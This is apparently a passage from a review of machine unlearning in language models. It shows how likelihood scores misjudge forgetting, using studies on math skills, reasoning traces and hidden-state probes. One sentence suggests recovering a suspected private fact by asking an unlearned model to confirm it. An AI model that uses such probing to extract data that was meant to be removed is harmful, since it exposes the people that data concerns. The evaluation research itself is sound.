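| Model | Forget-set problems solved (of 150) | Other MATH problems solved (of 200) | School mathematics problems solved (of 256) | Change for worked solution | Change for final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 45 | 77 | 188 | | |
| Gradient ascent on all weights | 22 | 56 | 172 | −0.143 | +0.975 |
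| MAST | 37 | 76 | 190 | −0.0117 | +0.078 |

After gradient ascent on all weights, the model solved about half as many forget-set problems as before, but the normalized probability of the final answer rose by a factor of e^0.975, or about 2.7. An evaluator who measured only the probability of final answers would have concluded that the model had improved on these problems.

MAST had a smaller effect in the same direction. Answers to eight problems changed from right to wrong, and none changed from wrong to right. For all eight, the worked solution became less likely, while the final answer's likelihood rose or stayed the same.

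The likelihood of the worked solution did fall, as intended, but averaging over tokens made the drop look small. A change of −0.143 lowers the normalized probability by only 13%. Over a 200-token solution, the total change is −28.6, which makes that exact solution more than a trillion times less likely. With MAST, the same solution would become only about ten times less likely. Neither number measures the chance of solving the problem, because a model can reach the right answer by many routes, and one wrong step can spoil a solution even if nearly all its tokens are still likely.

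Zhou and colleagues don't explain why the final answer became more likely. Since a log-probability can't exceed zero, an average rise of 0.975 means the final answer's normalized probability was at most 0.38 before unlearning. That is surprisingly low if the evaluator supplied the complete correct solution first, because the model could then largely copy the result. The answer may have been scored without the solution, but the paper's description doesn't make clear whether it was.

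These results concern a skill, so they don't directly show what happens to a stored fact. Gradient ascent on all weights also damaged the model's performance on other problems, which makes MAST's result more informative about targeted unlearning. But the case study of that result used only eight problems from one model.

Facts can also survive in the reasoning itself. For a reasoning model, the probability of an answer a to a question q is a sum over every reasoning text c that the model could write first:

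P(a|q) = Σ P(c|q) × P(a|q, c)

Suppose a model names the correct profession in nine out of ten reasoning texts, but has learned to end with "I don't know" and gives the correct final answer only 1% of the time. The answer likelihood P(a|q) is then 0.01, although a reader of the reasoning will usually find the correct profession.

In *R-TOFU*, Yoon, Jeung and No (2025) tested for this by adding invented reasoning to TOFU's questions and training an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on them. They scored forgetting separately for answers and reasoning, from 0 (nothing forgotten) to 1, without using likelihood for either. The answer score combines word overlap, similarity of meaning, and whether the generated answer implies the true one. The reasoning score combines a comparison of individual steps with a rating from a judge model.

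On the 1% task, training the model to replace only its final answers with "I don't know" gave a forgetting score of 0.92 for answers and 0.08 for reasoning. On the 5% task, the scores were 0.77 and 0.004. This gap is expected because the training loss ignored the reasoning. Training the model on reasoning that ended in uncertainty gave scores of 0.68 for answers and 0.53 for reasoning on the 1% task.

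Predictable wording accounts for part of the similarity these scores measure. The DeepSeek model already had an overlap of 0.40 with the forget-set answers before it learned the invented facts, and 0.74 afterwards. Without the same baseline for the reasoning, we can't tell from the scores exactly how much of each fact remained, but the gap between 0.92 and 0.08 is still large enough to matter.

Yoon and colleagues also forced models to skip their reasoning or keep it very short. One model, trained to refuse in both its reasoning and its answer, seemed to have forgotten everything by the fourth pass through the data, but its answers still overlapped strongly with the reference answers when they suppressed its reasoning.

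Suppressing the reasoning replaces the sum in the formula with P(a|q, c) for an empty c. Scoring the reference answer directly after the question measures something similar, and the result may be very different from the answer's probability when the model reasons normally. If the evaluator supplies the original reasoning first, that text may contain the answer, in which case the likelihood partly measures copying. A published likelihood for a reasoning model is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states which reasoning came before the answer.

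### Answers that a model recognizes but rarely produces

Low answer likelihood does not show that a model lacks the knowledge, even if the model has never gone through unlearning. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three ordinary models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions covering spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, had a judge model mark each one right or wrong, and added the correct answer if it was missing.

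They defined knowledge as the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score, and compared four ways to score an answer. The first two were the answer's string probability and its normalized probability. The third, P(True), was the probability that the model would reply "True" when shown the answer and asked whether it was correct. The fourth was a probe, a simple classifier trained on other questions to predict from the model's hidden states whether an answer is correct.

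One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same number. These are four of the six candidate answers for Gemma 2:

| Answer | Correct? | String probability | Normalized probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
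| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |

The model never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples, but the probe ranked it first. P(True) also gave it a high score, though no higher than the wrong answer "BMW Group". Length normalization moves "BMW Group" just above the correct answer "Volvo" because "BMW Group" has more tokens.

The probe detected more knowledge than any other score for every model and type of question. Its average lead over the next-best score was 40%, but this varied widely between models (57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama). P(True) always did better than the two likelihood scores, so these models were better at checking a proposed answer than at producing it. Someone who suspects a private fact could exploit this by asking an unlearned model to confirm it, although the study did not test unlearned models.

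For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it. Gekhman and colleagues describe these as facts that the model knows perfectly but can't generate.

Some of these cases could be due to chance. The Volvo question has only four wrong candidates, so a random ranking would put a given correct answer above all of them one time in five. The 9% amounts to about 16% of the questions without a correct sample. If many of those questions had few wrong candidates, chance could explain much of the result. The added correct answers came from a database, while the wrong ones came from the model, so the probe may have picked up a difference in style. Adding wrong answers from the same database would test this. The probe's overall lead is stronger evidence, because it uses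 all the answer pairs and appeared in all twelve combinations of model and question type.

A probe can also detect information that the model doesn't use when it writes. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised average accuracy only from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%. Accuracy rose to 32.0% when the researchers added correct answers that were missing from the samples, but a user who doesn't already know the answer can't do this. Like activation patching, the probe is therefore evidence about what the model's internal states contain, not about what the model will say when asked an ordinary question.

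### Likelihood and usable knowledge

In the table below, a fact or skill is usable if the model states the fact or solves the problem when it generates text normally.

| | Usable | Not usable |
|---|---|---|
| Low likelihood | After NPO on TOFU, the reference answer about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's language scored 0.06, but the model still replied that she writes in English. | After GradDiff, correct answers had an average log-likelihood of −673 in Ling and colleagues' changed-option test, and the model produced only degenerate text. |
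| High likelihood, or no fall | After gradient ascent on TOFU's 1% task, Cho and colleagues' model still predicted the original answers almost perfectly and repeated one word for word. | After MAST, the final answers to eight problems were at least as likely as before, but Zhou and colleagues' model no longer solved them. No example for a stored fact. |

The two examples on the right are weaker than those on the left. GradDiff destroyed harmless knowledge, so it shows damage rather than selective forgetting. The filtered biology models show missing knowledge more cleanly, but they never learned the facts, and their cloze results only rank the answers. The mathematics result reports only changes in likelihood, so the final answers may have been unlikely both before and after unlearning.

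The columns also depend on the task. For example, when a user asks for the manufacturer, the model will almost never answer "Volvo Buses", which puts this answer in the low-likelihood, not-usable cell. If the user instead proposes "Volvo Buses" and asks whether it is correct, the model may well confirm it, but it would be just as likely to confirm "BMW Group".
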